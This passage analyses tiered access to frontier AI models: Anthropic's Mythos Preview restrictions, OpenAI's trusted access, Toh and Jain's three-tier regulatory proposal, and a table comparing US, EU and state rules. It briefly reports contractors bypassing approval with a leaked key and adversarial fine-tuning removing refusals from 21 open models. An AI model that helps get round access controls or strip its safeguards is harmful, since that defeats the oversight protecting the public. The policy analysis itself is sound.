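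Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It kept the weights, withheld the model from the public, and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Keeping a model closed can give defenders months to do this work, but here only the selected organisations could use the model in that time.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme places fewer restrictions on defensive work by security professionals who verify their identity. During the government's cybersecurity review in the summer, OpenAI also limited new models to customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI decides who is trustworthy under the first arrangement, while the government has a veto under the second.

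A request to find a software flaw can look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, so filters can't reliably tell them apart. Vetted access also gives the provider evidence about the person making the request. But approved users can still misuse the model, and the contractors who got unfiltered access to Mythos Preview bypassed approval by using a leaked key.

### A proposal for three tiers

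Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, want to turn such arrangements into a general system run by regulators. Their proposal, published in autumn 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Public weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, including anonymous users | Yes |
| 2 | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable models | For some |
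| 3 | Frontier work | Vetted organisations, with full logging | No |

A regulator would rate each system on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and a combination of its stated purpose and evidence of safety. The system goes into the highest tier that any scale indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model that rates 2 for capability, 3 for autonomy, 1 for its field and 2 for purpose and safety goes into tier 3, so a developer can't use a harmless purpose to offset a dangerous ability.

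The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start other agents. A rating of 3 or 4 pushes a system towards tier 3 even when its other abilities are modest. This rule would be hard to apply to open models, because users can download a model and then make it more autonomous by connecting it to software tools. The regulator would have to rate what users could build from the model as well as what the developer released.

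Unlike most laws, the proposal also makes resistance to tampering part of the test. A system whose safeguards don't survive adversarial fine-tuning gets the narrowest access in its tier, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. But all 21 small open models that Hossain and colleagues attacked became highly compliant with harmful requests. Read literally, this test could push educational models out of the tier that Toh and Jain want to keep fully open. A regulator could avoid that by testing what harm an altered model enables, and ignoring the loss of refusals in models too weak to enable serious harm.

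Toh and Jain see hosted fine-tuning as safer than open weights because a provider can detect an attack and revoke the resulting model. The experiments support the claim about revocation more strongly than the one about detection. In several studies, providers trained and served models that complied with harmful requests, so detection depends on checks that the provider has to build. The proposal lets its tiers determine fine-tuning rights and sets no rule on distillation. It suggests using distilled models for education, although a student model can pick up abilities that its trainer never intended to pass on.

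### Cost, exclusion and the choice of gatekeeper

Testing every model, checking users and keeping records would cost money, and Toh and Jain give no budget. They also accept that the science of evaluation is still young. A large developer could handle this work more easily than a university group, so these requirements might favour the companies whose power open weights are supposed to dilute. Limiting formal reviews to models near the frontier would reduce the cost, but regulators would then need a reliable way to spot dangerous specialised models below the frontier.

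Vetting also shuts out honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 50 of them intend harm. If vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones, it keeps out 45 malicious applicants and 995 honest ones, or about 22 honest people for each malicious one, and still lets in five who intend harm. That may be acceptable for a model that could help with a biological weapon but not for one that speeds up ordinary fraud.

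The burden would fall more heavily on independent researchers and people in poorer countries, who are less likely to have an institution that can vouch for them. The criteria can also be crude. The June directive's nationality rule barred Anthropic's own staff and ended up cutting off Americans too. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, but they hope that a broad second tier and access for vetted researchers would limit the harm.

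The hardest objection to answer may be about who acts as gatekeeper. A developer can classify its own models quickly, but nobody independent checks the result. A legislature has more authority but acts slowly and has to use coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international body publishing shared criteria as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. That comparison is optimistic, because companies and countries benefit from sharing protocols, while a country can gain by admitting users whom others reject.

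The US framework, the closest thing to a working example, has the opposite design. Its criteria are secret, and the director of the NSA decides. Some secrecy about hacking tests is reasonable, because developers could train for published tests and attackers could learn from them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who may become a trusted partner, because rejected applicants need to know what to correct.

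Toh and Jain expect that even under a fair system, some weights will leak and some developers abroad will publish theirs anyway. They therefore present tiers as a way to make uncontrolled frontier models rarer and more expensive to obtain.

### The documents compared

A dash means that the document, as published or reported, has no specific rule.

| Document | Dividing line | Hosted fine-tuning | Distillation | Theft of weights |
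|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | Public weights, with monitoring instead of restriction | – | – | – |
| US export rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | Closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | – | – | Licences for sending weights abroad |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Developer chooses open or closed | – | – | Help for developers |
| NSTM-4, April 2026 | Unauthorised copying on an industrial scale | – | Shared information, best practices, possible penalties | – |
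| H.R. 8283, 2026 (bill) | Extraction attacks by entities of concern | – | Public list, possible sanctions | – |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Hacking ability | – | – | Security terms for models shared with the government |
| Framework under the order, August 2026 | Closed weights and high capability, as reported | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 (lifted) | Two named models and the user's nationality | – | – | – |
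| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Who can disable or modify a government system | – | Help for willing developers | Help for willing developers |
| EU AI Act, guidelines and Code of Practice | Open licence for lighter duties, computing for stricter ones | Customer usually becomes a provider above a third of the original computing | – | Security duty for systemic-risk models |
| California's SB 53 | Computing and company revenue | – | – | Published plan for securing unreleased weights |
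| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Computing and its cost | – | Covers some distilled models | Counts as a safety incident |
| Toh and Jain's proposal, 2026 | Capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety | Depends on the tier | – | Accepted as a limit of the system |
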